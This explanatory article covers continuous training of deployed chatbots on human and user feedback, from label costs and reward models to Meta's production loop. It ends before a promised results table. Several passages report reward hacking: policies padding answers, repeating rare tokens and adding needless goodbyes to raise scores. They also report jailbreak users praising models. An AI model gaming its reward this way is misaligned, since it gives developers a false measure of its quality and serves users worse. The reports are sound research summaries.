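# Training deployed AI systems continuously on human feedback, and what the labelling costs

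## How human feedback trains a model, and what continuous training changes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, and after this phase it will continue a question as readily as answer it. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a model at this stage was given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. A model that had gone through RLHF and related training answered in two sentences.

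Developers use human feedback to train models for qualities that people recognise but struggle to define, such as tone or tact. The method grew out of experiments in 2017 in which people chose between clips of agents playing Atari games. The standard recipe for assistants comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), in which a team at OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 to follow instructions and named the result InstructGPT. The team's raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI later used the same methods for ChatGPT, with slight changes to the data collection.

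In the simplest form of training on human feedback, the developer gathers human judgments, trains the model on them, releases it and stops. After release, the model still receives new prompts and fails in new ways. Continuous training repeats the process on the deployed model for as long as the product is in use. How much human judgment a company must keep buying to do this is an open question.

### From a comparison to a better answer

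Engineers call the language model being trained the "policy." People can't usefully compare its answers until it can answer prompts, so Ouyang and colleagues first had contractors write good answers, then fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. Preference training starts from this fine-tuned model.

The first step is to collect comparisons. The policy produces two answers to one prompt, and a rater, a person paid to judge them, picks the better one. Each judgment is a label. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* that people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. The label only compares the answers, so even if both are wrong, it still carries information about which is less wrong. To speed up the work, the InstructGPT team had its roughly 40 contractors rank four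 to nine answers at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 comparisons. But 36 comparisons from one ranking provide less information than 36 separate ones because they overlap heavily. When the team shuffled them into the dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data.

That reward model is the second step. It is a model, usually a copy of the language model with a new output layer, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. Raters never supply such numbers, only choices, so the developer needs a formula that ties one to the other. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

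P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the rewards of the two answers. Suppose answer A has a reward of 1.0 and answer B a reward of 0.0. Then exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that a rater will pick A about 73% of the time. Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Rewards of 101 and 100 give 73% again, because the formula uses only the difference between the two rewards.

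Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters until it gives high probability to the choices raters made. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B, so an unexpected label shifts the scores more than an expected one. Liu and colleagues show that, if the model's internal representation of the text stays fixed, this procedure is logistic regression on the differences between answers.

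The result is imprecise, partly because raters disagree. The raters who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of some groups of raters. The models predicted those raters' choices with 72.4% accuracy and other raters' choices with 69.6% accuracy.

In the third step, the policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. This step needs no human labels, and the InstructGPT team used none for its 31,000 prompts. This makes the method economical, because a reward model trained on a limited number of labels can score any number of answers.

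It is also where the method goes wrong. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the raters, and hard training against it turns up its errors. Lambert describes policies that drift into long, confident answers of no extra use, or that repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores. The name for this is reward hacking: raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Developers restrain it by charging the policy for drifting away from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this step. What the training maximises, on average, is

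reward − β × log(probability of the answer under the policy ÷ its probability under the reference model)

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. With β at 0.1, an answer that the policy has become twenty times likelier to give than the reference model loses 0.3 points. Most implementations in 2026 still use a penalty of this kind. It keeps the policy near the region where the reward model is reliable, but improving the reward model itself takes new information about what people prefer.

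### Manual rules and static datasets

New human labels are slow and expensive to collect, and developers have two cheaper things to train on. One is the manual rule, a check, penalty or filter coded by hand. Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A few lines of code can test that. A program can also compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. A rule takes a programmer's time to write, but it can then run on millions of answers at almost no cost and give consistent results. Developers now train extensively on automatic checks where answers are plainly right or wrong.

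The goldfish check, though, doesn't measure whether the poem is good, and "Go. Go. Go." would pass it. A length penalty has the same defect, because it cuts padding but also cuts answers that need to be long. One can add more rules to catch these cases, but training will tend to push the policy toward whatever failures the rules don't cover. Lambert thinks nobody can capture human preferences in a single hand-written reward function, and that this is why the field turned to comparisons.

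InstructGPT did use manual rules to decide what went into its data, but not to decide which answer was better. The team removed prompts that shared a long opening with others, took no more than 200 prompts from any one user, and filtered personal information out of the training prompts. A product could keep all these rules and still get its whole training signal from people.

The other cheap option is a static dataset of labels that a developer collected once, on answers from an old policy. Reusing the labels costs nothing, and a team can rerun an experiment on identical data. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the stored comparisons, without a reward model. According to Lambert, DPO performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning in controlled tests, but developers use it widely because it is much simpler.

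When the policy changes, a reward model trained on the old policy's answers has to score kinds of answers it was not trained on, a problem that *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Ziegler and colleagues, already described. If the old policy always wrote one paragraph, for example, the labels contain no evidence about whether three pages would be better. The reward model will still score both lengths, and training will push the policy toward the one with the higher score. People's preferences also change, and a fixed set of labels does not reflect those changes.

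The remedy is on-policy data, which means answers from the current version of the policy. In preference training the term is used somewhat loosely, and Lambert lets it cover answers from the current family of models. How necessary the remedy is remains disputed. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, were trained on pairs in which the better answer came from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the worse from one with 0.6 billion. Neither Qwen model was the one being trained. The theory is that the contrast between the answers matters more than their source. These results are a counterexample to the idea that stored data must fail. The approach seems most applicable where a stronger model already exists to set the standard. It helps less with faults peculiar to a deployed policy, since those appear only in that policy's own answers.

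### Offline, periodic and online training

According to the survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), the terms "online" and "offline" have no agreed definition: some writers call ordinary RLHF online because the reward model scores new answers during training, while others call it offline because the reward model is fixed. Anyone counting human work needs to know when people give labels and when the models change.

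| Type of training | When people give labels | When the models change | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Once, before training | Once, after all the labels are in | The starting policy |
| Periodic | In rounds | After each round | The policy from the previous round |
| Online | Throughout | After every small batch | The policy as of the previous batch |

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind compared offline, periodic and online training on a nine-billion-parameter model. They gathered comparisons in batches of 64. The offline version took every comparison from the starting policy, then fitted one reward model and optimised the policy once. The periodic version retrained the reward model and the policy from their initial state after every 400 batches, or 25,600 comparisons, using everything gathered so far. The online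 version adjusted both models after each batch without resetting them.

Shorter periods give better results because the labelled answers are closer to those the policy now gives, but they require the developer to train from scratch more often. Online training avoids this by making small adjustments instead. Online training also changes the role of the reference model. Asghari and colleagues tied the policy to a running average of its own recent parameters, so the reference model followed the policy as it changed. A reference model of this kind limits how fast the policy drifts, but not how far it can drift over a year.

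The experiment makes online training look better than it would with human labellers, because its "human" choices came from a simulator that answers immediately, while people take time. The simulator was a reward model built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. Ziegler and colleagues, who worked with real labels in 2019, planned for the delay by retraining their reward model 19 times during a run of two million episodes and pausing the run whenever the labels fell behind schedule.

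Offline training became the norm because of cost. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023) presents RLHF as naturally an online problem that developers turned into an offline one because asking people about every response was too expensive. Updating a large model is also expensive, which favoured large batches over constant adjustment. Even so, some developers worked in rounds early on. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a weekly cycle in which crowdworkers talked to the newest model and supplied new comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their reward-model and policy steps "can be iterated continuously", though in practice most of their comparisons came from earlier policies trained only to imitate written answers.

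*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes most implementations as offline. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, reports that production systems rarely stop at a single pass. Both can be true if the first mostly describes published research and the second describes companies with a product to maintain. Most such companies train periodically, which is not online training in the strict sense, even when the rounds are close together. "Continuous" can cover both periodic and online training, provided the rounds continue.

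### Three questions about a continuous loop

The easiest of the three questions is whether the loop can run at all, and it can. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, turns its users' responses into rewards and has shipped a new version of its model as often as every five hours. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) argues that a deployed agent that already receives a reward signal and will never be perfect should keep learning from that signal, and that waiting for people to decide when to update it gives up performance indefinitely. The argument is good where the signal exists, but getting one is the hard part for a chat assistant, because conversations don't come with rewards.

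Whether the loop can run without paid raters is therefore a separate question. Users might supply the judgments, through ratings or what they do with an answer, and another language model might supply some. But a loop that runs on live traffic may still need paid labels. For example, *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), Meta's account of improving its conversational models in production, thanks a colleague for finding annotation vendors.

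Continuous training repeats a cycle of collecting feedback, updating the models, testing and releasing, so a company may have to keep buying human labels instead of buying one static dataset. The InstructGPT reward model used 33,000 prompts. A company that labelled a new set of that size every week would need 1.7 million prompts a year, and one that did so for a new release every five hours would need nearly 58 million. No sensible company would buy labels on that scale, so the cost depends on how many of the old judgments stay valid from one cycle to the next.

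## Choosing the source of feedback: paid raters, user ratings or user behaviour

A company that wants to keep training its model can get feedback from three sources. It can pay raters to compare answers, give users a button or an emoji for rating them, or use what users do next, such as copying an answer, rewording the question or giving up. Ratings and behaviour are both user signals, meaning they come from people who use the product for their own purposes and aren't paid to judge it.

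Paid raters give the company the most control. It chooses the prompts, shows raters two answers to each, and can ask about things that users rarely report, such as whether the answer to a dangerous request was safe. It also has to pay for every label and write instructions, which introduce a bias. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, object that raters who follow a guideline express the preferences of the researchers who wrote it. Raters also don't need the answer themselves, so they have to guess at things the user would know, such as whether a cover letter sounds like the person who asked for it.

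User ratings cost nothing per label, but few people give them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) say in *DRIFT* that 1–3% of users do, and that these users' opinions are often extreme. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* that frequent requests for ratings can also make people less satisfied with a product.

Behaviour is more plentiful and harder to interpret, and researchers don't agree on how much of it counts as feedback. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, had a language model sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. It classed 82% of them as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and marked feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages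 and in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onward. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap, since Liu and colleagues counted a reworded request as negative feedback. Automatic labelling may explain some of it too. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, found only 36% of the feedback that Liu and colleagues had marked in the same conversations.

| | Paid raters | User ratings | User behaviour |
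|---|---|---|---|
| Price | A fee for every label | No fee, but requests can annoy users | No fee, but someone or something must interpret it |
| Volume | Whatever the budget allows | 1–3% of users | Every logged conversation, though many messages contain no verdict |
| Noise | Raters often disagree | A tap gives no reason | The same act can have several causes |
| Bias | The company's guidelines | People with strong opinions | Kinds of answer that prompt people to act |
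| Delay | Time to brief raters and collect labels | Immediate, but slow to accumulate | Immediate for a reply, a week or two for a user's return |

### Meta's three tests for a user signal

Han and colleagues at Meta propose three tests for a feedback signal. There must be enough of it to train on, it should correlate with long-term satisfaction, and it should be easy to read as positive or negative. They admit that choosing one "often begins with 'vibes'". They chose the Love reaction, a heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can add by pressing and holding a message.

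To test the link with satisfaction, the team looked at whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day, controlling for how active they were that day. Hearts had the strongest positive correlation with staying, ahead of thumbs up, while thumbs down correlated with leaving. This only weakly supports training on hearts, because people who already like a chatbot will probably both give hearts and come back. The correlation doesn't show that a model that gets more hearts will keep more users. Han and colleagues leave training for retention to future work.

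Training on hearts requires a lot of traffic, because only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The team's training set held a million messages, of which 100,000 had hearts. At a rate of 0.1%, it takes about 100 million messages to collect that many. Meta has enough traffic to do this, but a company whose users receive 50,000 messages a day would need five and a half years, by which time it would have replaced the model many times.

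The team used these data to train a reward model built on the eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. The model takes up to ten turns of conversation and an answer, and predicts the probability that the answer will get a heart. On conversations from after the training period, it ranked a message with a heart above one without a heart about 85% of the time.

A user who gives an answer a heart, unlike a rater, has no second answer to compare it with. The user may have liked the answer, or may have been enjoying the conversation anyway. Han and colleagues estimated how much the missing comparison matters, using a public dataset of paired answers. They randomly discarded one answer from each pair, trained a reward model on the rest, and found that its accuracy at picking the better answer fell by only 3%. But the labels in that dataset were deliberate judgments about answers, so the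 experiment doesn't measure what is lost when a heart given in passing replaces a judgment.

The reward model was very good at forecasting hearts. The team used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on 10,000 fixed prompts, then compared the average scores with the results for hearts in A/B tests, which assign users at random to the old or the new model. The correlation was 0.95. Even a company that never trains on the reward model could therefore use it to flag a bad release before any user sees it. But ten versions is a small sample, and Meta hadn't trained any of them to earn hearts. The forecasts are more likely to fail once a chatbot is trained to raise its score, because it can learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

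### What training on hearts gained and lost

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight given to hearts. In all three, they gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best, and training made the model more likely to give similar answers, with a KL penalty to limit drift. Each run took one to two days on 256 high-end graphics processors.

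| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% |

The changes in hearts come from an A/B test with about a million prompts for each version. They are small in absolute terms, from roughly 1,000 hearts per million messages to 1,097 in one case and 1,280 in the other. Hearts are so rare that even a test of this size leaves the smaller gain uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 19%. The true interval is probably wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as an independent trial, but Meta randomised users, and one user can give many hearts.

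The version with 28% more hearts lost 16% of its helpfulness score, and both versions trained on hearts broke safety rules more often than the one that wasn't. The paper's introduction understates these losses when it reports more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". The version that gave hearts a smaller weight is the better compromise, with a loss of about 4% in helpfulness.

Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship advice and companionship, and the most visible change in the answers was a more cheerful tone. With the larger weight, the model also began saying needless goodbyes, a case of reward hacking. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

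Hearts added a third objective to two that still depended on paid work. The helpfulness reward model was trained on raters' comparisons, and the safety reward model on experts' labels of harmful answers. The experiment is therefore not evidence that a company could stop buying labels. Meta's later system for social chat also used annotation vendors.

### Why behaviour misleads

Han and colleagues counted every message without a heart as a negative example. That is convenient, but most people who are happy with an answer do nothing about it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe the problem with a simple model, using copying as the example:

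P(user copies the answer) = P(user likes it) × P(user is inclined to act)

Suppose users like 80% of factual answers and 80% of chatty ones. They copy half of the factual answers they like, perhaps into a document, but only 5% of the chatty ones they like. Overall, they copy 40% of factual answers and 4% of chatty ones. A reward model that treats every uncopied answer as a failure will rate factual answers ten times as highly, although users liked both kinds equally. Training on that reward would make a friendly chatbot dry and factual.

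User feedback can also penalise correct refusals, because users are unlikely to reward a model for refusing a dangerous request. Han and colleagues found that their reward model marked down valid refusals and that filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped. They left the bias in and relied on the safety reward model to counteract it. Users may also praise harmful answers. Liu and colleagues found that prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than prompts picked at random. In LMSYS, a collection of chats from a site where people go to test models, many of the praised answers came from jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions), where users praised the model to encourage it to continue.

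Experiments by Peng and colleagues suggest that users' complaints about proper refusals can seriously harm a reward model even when they are rare. Among 186,000 examples drawn from WildChat, they found and corrected 572 (0.3%) in which a user had complained about a proper refusal. Without the correction, their reward model's accuracy at preferring a proper refusal to a harmful answer fell from 90% to 29%. A few hundred bad labels can have this effect if they make up most of the model's training data on refusals. The problem may therefore be serious even though Liu and colleagues also found that refusals made up less than 3% of answers and were no more common before complaints than elsewhere.

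The correction also made the reward model worse on harmless prompts, a drawback to which Peng and colleagues give little attention. The helpful answer is the right one on these prompts, and the corrected model chose it 72% of the time, compared with 97% for the uncorrected model. The correction was still worth making, but it replaced a strong bias against refusing with a weaker bias towards refusing.

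### Training on complaints

Complaints look like the most promising kind of user behaviour because they often explain what went wrong. Liu and colleagues tested whether the explanation helps. They took 20,000 conversations in which users had complained and used GPT-4o-mini to write better answers, either from scratch or using the complaint. They then fine-tuned two older seven-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the new answers. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen conversations.

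Using the complaint raised scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, but lowered them in all four on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. With the WildChat data, for instance, Vicuna's MT-Bench score rose from 6.38 to 6.86, while Mistral's WildBench score dropped from 51.7 to 31.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. On WildBench, picking out conversations with complaints also worked no better than picking conversations at random.

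Most of the improvement in these experiments came from GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than the two being trained. Mistral's WildBench score rose from −19 to 49 when it trained on GPT-4o-mini's answers to random LMSYS conversations, without any user feedback. When Liu and colleagues removed GPT-4o-mini and trained Vicuna toward answers that users had praised and away from those they had criticised, its WildBench score fell on both datasets.

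The *DRIFT* experiments by Wang and colleagues went better, without a stronger model to write the new answers. In their data, users expressed dissatisfaction in 12% of conversations and satisfaction in only 5%, so they built the method around complaints. Each answer a user had complained about became the worse half of a pair. In each round, the current policy was given the complaint and generated a new answer as the better half. After two rounds of DPO, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model had gone from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench. When they instead used praised answers as the better half, the score fell to 37.9.

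On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's, the same Qwen model's win rate rose from 37.7% to 46.6%. AI judges tend to favour long answers, and with a correction for length the win rate rose from 39.7% to 42.7%. A warm-up stage produced 2.4 of those 3.0 points, using 491 conversations in which a user disliked one answer and then liked the revision. These were real comparisons, made by the person who wanted the answer.

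### Three attempts at repair

Peng and colleagues tried to train a general-purpose reward model, WildReward, on users' follow-up messages. They had an open language model, gpt-oss-120b, sort the messages into five levels of satisfaction, from outright rejection to explicit thanks, and told it to label a message neutral unless there was strong evidence otherwise. They then recovered about 12,000 positive examples from the neutral messages by looking for ones on the same topic as nearby praise, corrected the refusals, and dropped the remaining neutral messages.

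That left four levels, numbered 1 to 4. The reward model estimates the chance that a user's satisfaction exceeds each level, and adds up the results:

reward = 1 + P(above 1) + P(above 2) + P(above 3)

If those chances are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6. Unlike a Bradley–Terry reward, this number is meaningful on its own, so a company can compare scores across unrelated prompts or set a minimum.

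WildReward, which has eight billion parameters, scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, an important test in which the worse answer has the more attractive style. The best of the much larger reward models trained on comparisons scored 62.8%. WildReward did worse on RewardBench, with 86.0% against 95.1%, and slightly worse at predicting people's preferences. Peng and colleagues also found that, for the same amount of data, a reward model improved when the data came from ten times as many users. This is an advantage of user signals, because no company will hire that many raters.

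They then used WildReward to train an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 prompts. The average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6 when WildReward scored fresh answers from the model as it trained (on-policy data), but only to 58.6 when it scored answers collected beforehand. No rater labelled anything, but the loop still depended on a large language model to interpret users' messages, and the team checked those interpretations by hand on 100 examples.

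Wang, Yang and colleagues went after silence instead. Their method, ImplicitRM, trains two estimators side by side. One predicts how likely a user is to like an answer, p, and the other how likely the user is to act, t. For an answer that nobody copied, the chance that the user liked it anyway is

p × (1 − t) / (1 − p × t)

In the example above, this lowers the probability from 80% to 67% for an uncopied factual answer and to 79% for an uncopied chatty one. The lack of a copy is therefore mild evidence against the factual answer and almost none against the chatty one. The reward model trains on these probabilities instead of a flat "no", and the method recalculates them as training proceeds.

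Wang, Yang and colleagues tested this on three public datasets of rated answers, hiding most of the ratings to imitate users who don't react. On one, UltraFeedback, a reward model that counted a missing reaction as disapproval explained 15% of the variation in the true ratings. ImplicitRM explained 52%, and the best rival method explained 48%. ImplicitRM's advantage was largest when few satisfied users reacted, as is usual in real products.

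Logs record only the product of p and t, so when users seldom copy a certain kind of answer, the data may not show whether they dislike it or like it but have no reason to copy it. The proof that ImplicitRM is unbiased assumes that its estimates have already separated these two cases correctly. The experiments used simulated reactions and assumed that every copy was a sign of approval, so they don't show whether the method can separate the cases with real users. One remedy would be to pay people to rate a sample of the answers that got no reaction, which would take far fewer labels than labelling everything.

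Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a reward model altogether. They rely on the fact that a model can usually correct itself once it has read the user's complaint. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet", and objects that they wanted only yes or no. The method shows the model the original question together with the objection, and recalculates how probable each word of its original answer would have been. The signal for each word is

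log(probability with the user's reply) − log(probability without it)

If a word's probability drops from 0.6 to 0.15, its signal is −1.39, and training makes that word less likely next time. The probability drops for the superfluous words but not for "YES". When the user changes the subject, the probabilities hardly move and the model learns almost nothing, as it should.

An eight-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on all five tests after training on 14,000 WildChat conversations that earlier researchers had selected for the feedback they contained. The gains were modest, such as from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions. A four-billion-parameter model gained 8 points on AlpacaEval 2 but got slightly worse at hard mathematics and coding prompts. With unselected conversations, the larger model gained less and also got slightly worse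 at the hard prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a sincere correction from an attempt to push the model into bad behaviour, since a jailbreaker's follow-up also shows clearly what the user wanted.

Some companies may want to use signals that users don't know they are giving. Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of 59 paid and consenting workers as they read answers. Predictions of which of two answers a worker preferred were right 55% of the time using the text alone and 64% of the time with the recordings. Mouse movements contributed more than gaze, and recording them doesn't require filming users. But labels with 64% accuracy are still poor, and the study tested workers who had been asked to read and compare answers rather than ordinary users.

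### What happens when a model learns from its users every night

Most of this evidence comes from stored conversations, often with older models, so it can't show what happens when a deployed model trains on its users' replies every night, building on its earlier training. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested this with simulated users and a Qwen model of 0.6 billion parameters, small enough for a phone. Each day the model handled 30 requests in WebShop, a simulated online store, and the user replied after each one. Each night the model trained on the attempts judged successful, and the experiments varied who or what made that judgement.

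Before any training, the model scored 13 out of 100 on a fixed test. When the true outcome of each purchase determined what it learned from, it reached 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, it averaged 55 after a week and 27 after two. In five year-long runs where it also saw the user's reply when judging, its score peaked at about 52 in the first week and ended at an average of 5.

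Kongsilp then gave the job of scoring to a separate model that read only the request, the reply and what the user did next. This model stayed fixed during each run, so the assistant being trained couldn't corrupt it. One version gave full marks when users who had got nothing politely thanked the assistant for trying and left. Three of five runs trained on one to three such failures on the first night, fell to between 0 and 3 points, and never recovered.

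An improved reader first decided whether the reply was a clear verdict, then whether the verdict was good. It misread 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as success, down from 15.8% with the earlier version. Four of five runs scored 53–60 after two weeks, close to the 63 achieved with true outcomes, but they fell to 36–44 by day 30 and 9–22 by day 60. At most 10% of the attempts these runs learned from were failures. However, the stricter reader accepted only about two attempts a day, while training on true outcomes used about 20. This shortage is the likely explanation for the decline, but Kongsilp leaves the cause open because a test that limits the true outcomes to two a day has not yet been run.

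In a further experiment, the model worked in customer service, where customers couldn't see the company's database. The reader correctly recognised that the customers were sincerely grateful, but in 80% of the conversations it accepted, the model had failed to do what they asked. After 30 days, the share of test tasks completed by a version with 1.7 billion parameters had fallen from 23% to 4%. The customers' feedback doesn't explain the whole decline, because the same model also fell to 13% when it was trained on true outcomes.

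These models are tiny, and in WebShop they mostly learned to complete a purchase at all. A large model that mixes user signals with other training data should be much harder to damage in one night. The customer-service result is the most likely to apply to large models, because it doesn't depend on the model's size. Users can't report mistakes they don't notice, and they may thank the model for an answer that contains a wrong dosage, a subtle bug or an invented citation. Finding such errors takes someone with the time and knowledge to check, usually someone who is paid.

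### Consent, privacy and business contracts

A company can't train on a feedback signal, however good it is, without the right to do so. Meta's researchers used de-identified conversations under the platform's terms of service, after an internal compliance review. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms show how much traffic such rules can exclude.

According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, the company may train on conversations from personal ChatGPT plans unless the user opts out. By default, it does not train on data from its business, enterprise and education plans or from its API. Organisations can choose to share some data, but sharing of evaluation and fine-tuning data is off by default. Parents may control the training setting for a linked teenager's account.

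Anthropic says it may use consumers' chats with its model Claude to improve its models if the user has allowed it, a safety review has flagged the chat, the user has submitted the chat as feedback, or the user has otherwise given explicit permission. It uses flagged chats mainly to train its safety systems. It excludes incognito chats even for users who have allowed training. Anthropic says it may also use commercial customers' chats if those customers send feedback or otherwise agree.

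At both companies, a thumbs up or down overrides the user's general training setting. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that if a user rates an answer, the entire conversation may be used for training, even if that user has opted out. Anthropic stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years and separates it from the user's ID before using it. For users who have opted out, and for many business customers, a rating may therefore be the only user signal that the provider can train on. But people choose which conversations to rate, and someone working on a confidential contract has good reason not to rate any of the answers.

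The permitted data therefore over-represent consumers. A provider that trains on them will learn much more about companionship and homework than about the work its business customers pay for. A provider that sells mainly to businesses may process millions of conversations a day but have permission to learn from very few. It can ask customers to opt in, perhaps in return for a discount, or pay raters with relevant expertise to write realistic requests and judge the answers.

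## Running the loop: from user traffic to a new release

Anthropic published an early account of repeatedly retraining a model on human feedback. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with a 52-billion-parameter assistant and picked the better of two answers at each turn. For about five weeks, the team retrained its models roughly once a week and gave the crowdworkers the new versions to talk to.

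The team did this because its reward models became less reliable as the answers improved. Early labels mostly compared mediocre answers, so they contained little evidence about which of two good answers people would prefer. In each round the team collected comparisons of answers from its best policies, added them to the earlier comparisons, and trained new reward models and policies on the whole set. RLHF tends to make a policy's answers more alike, so the crowdworkers talked to several versions of the policy at once to keep the data varied.

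The weekly rounds produced 22,000 comparisons, or about 4,400 a week, on top of 96,000 earlier ones about helpfulness. To check that the improvement didn't come only from having more data, Bai and colleagues trained two policies on datasets of equal size. One used 44,000 comparisons of the initial model's answers. The other used about 15,000 of those, 15,000 from an intermediate stage and 15,000 from the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This is good evidence for refreshing the answers that people label, but weaker evidence for doing it every week, since only a third of the mixture came from the weekly rounds. Anthropic also paid the people who chatted with the models, so the experiment doesn't show that the loop works on a product's own traffic.

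### Meta's loop for chatbot characters

*CharacterFlywheel* describes a loop that runs on a product. Meta built 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024, and Meta released the other eight between August 2024 and March 2025, 19 to 41 days apart.

A cycle starts with sampling, because users have millions of conversations with the current version, far more than the team can use. The team filters out unsafe and private material, groups conversations with similar meanings, thins out near-duplicates and adjusts the mix of what remains.

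Raters then label some of this sample. They read a character's description and a stored conversation, and judge the last answer. In other sessions, they chat with the character and judge every turn. They choose the more engaging of two answers, flag faults such as needless refusals, and rewrite poor answers. In some sessions, they mildly provoke the character to see whether it stays in role.

Meta trains two 70-billion-parameter reward models on the comparisons. One scores a single answer, while the other compares two answers and picks the better. Only the single-answer model guides reinforcement learning, but Meta uses both in testing, so a policy that has learned to exploit one still has to score well on the other. Smaller models predict user signals, such as whether the user will reply within ten minutes or give a thumbs up. Meta found these too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning,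 so it uses them only to help rank answers in the next step. Paid raters therefore still supply the main reward.

That next step is rejection sampling. As in Meta's experiment with hearts, the reward model picks the best of several answers to each prompt, and the team keeps that answer if its score is high enough. Some of the answers come from models with 405 billion parameters, which Meta trains in the same way but doesn't deploy because they cost more to run. This lets the smaller deployed model learn from answers it might not have written itself. The team rebuilds this dataset from recent traffic for every new version.

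Training starts from Meta's general-purpose Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters. The team fine-tunes it on the selected answers together with older data, then uses a little direct preference optimisation (DPO) for urgent fixes to safety and style. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a stored conversation, and an algorithm in the GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) family compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If four answers get rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the average is 3, so training makes the last answer more likely and the first two less likely.

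For this stage, the team picks conversations whose scores vary widely, because a wide spread suggests that the model sometimes gets the answer wrong. It decided against picking those with the lowest average scores because the reward model gave lower scores to long conversations, and this rule would have over-represented role-play and romance fourfold.

Before releasing a candidate, the team runs automatic tests and has people try to provoke unsafe answers. It compares the candidate with the previous version using the reward models, and measures faults such as preachiness and walls of text. It also runs standard academic tests, but evidently tolerates some drop in those scores. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the original Llama model scored 86%, version 7 scored 67% and version 14 scored 56%. This is a reasonable sacrifice for a product whose users come to chat, but the same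 release test would be unsuitable for a general assistant.

Finally, an A/B test runs for seven days, usually with 10% of traffic in each group.

### How much engagement rose

Meta judges its A/B tests by two measures. Breadth is the share of days on which a user was active, averaged over all users in the group. Depth is the amount of activity, such as messages sent, averaged over users who were active at all. Meta reports each as a percentage change:

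lift = 100 × (average in the test group ÷ average in the control group − 1)

If control users were active on 2.0 days out of seven and test users on 2.1, the lift in breadth would be 5%. The table gives the results for the eight versions after launch, with approximate 95% margins of error.

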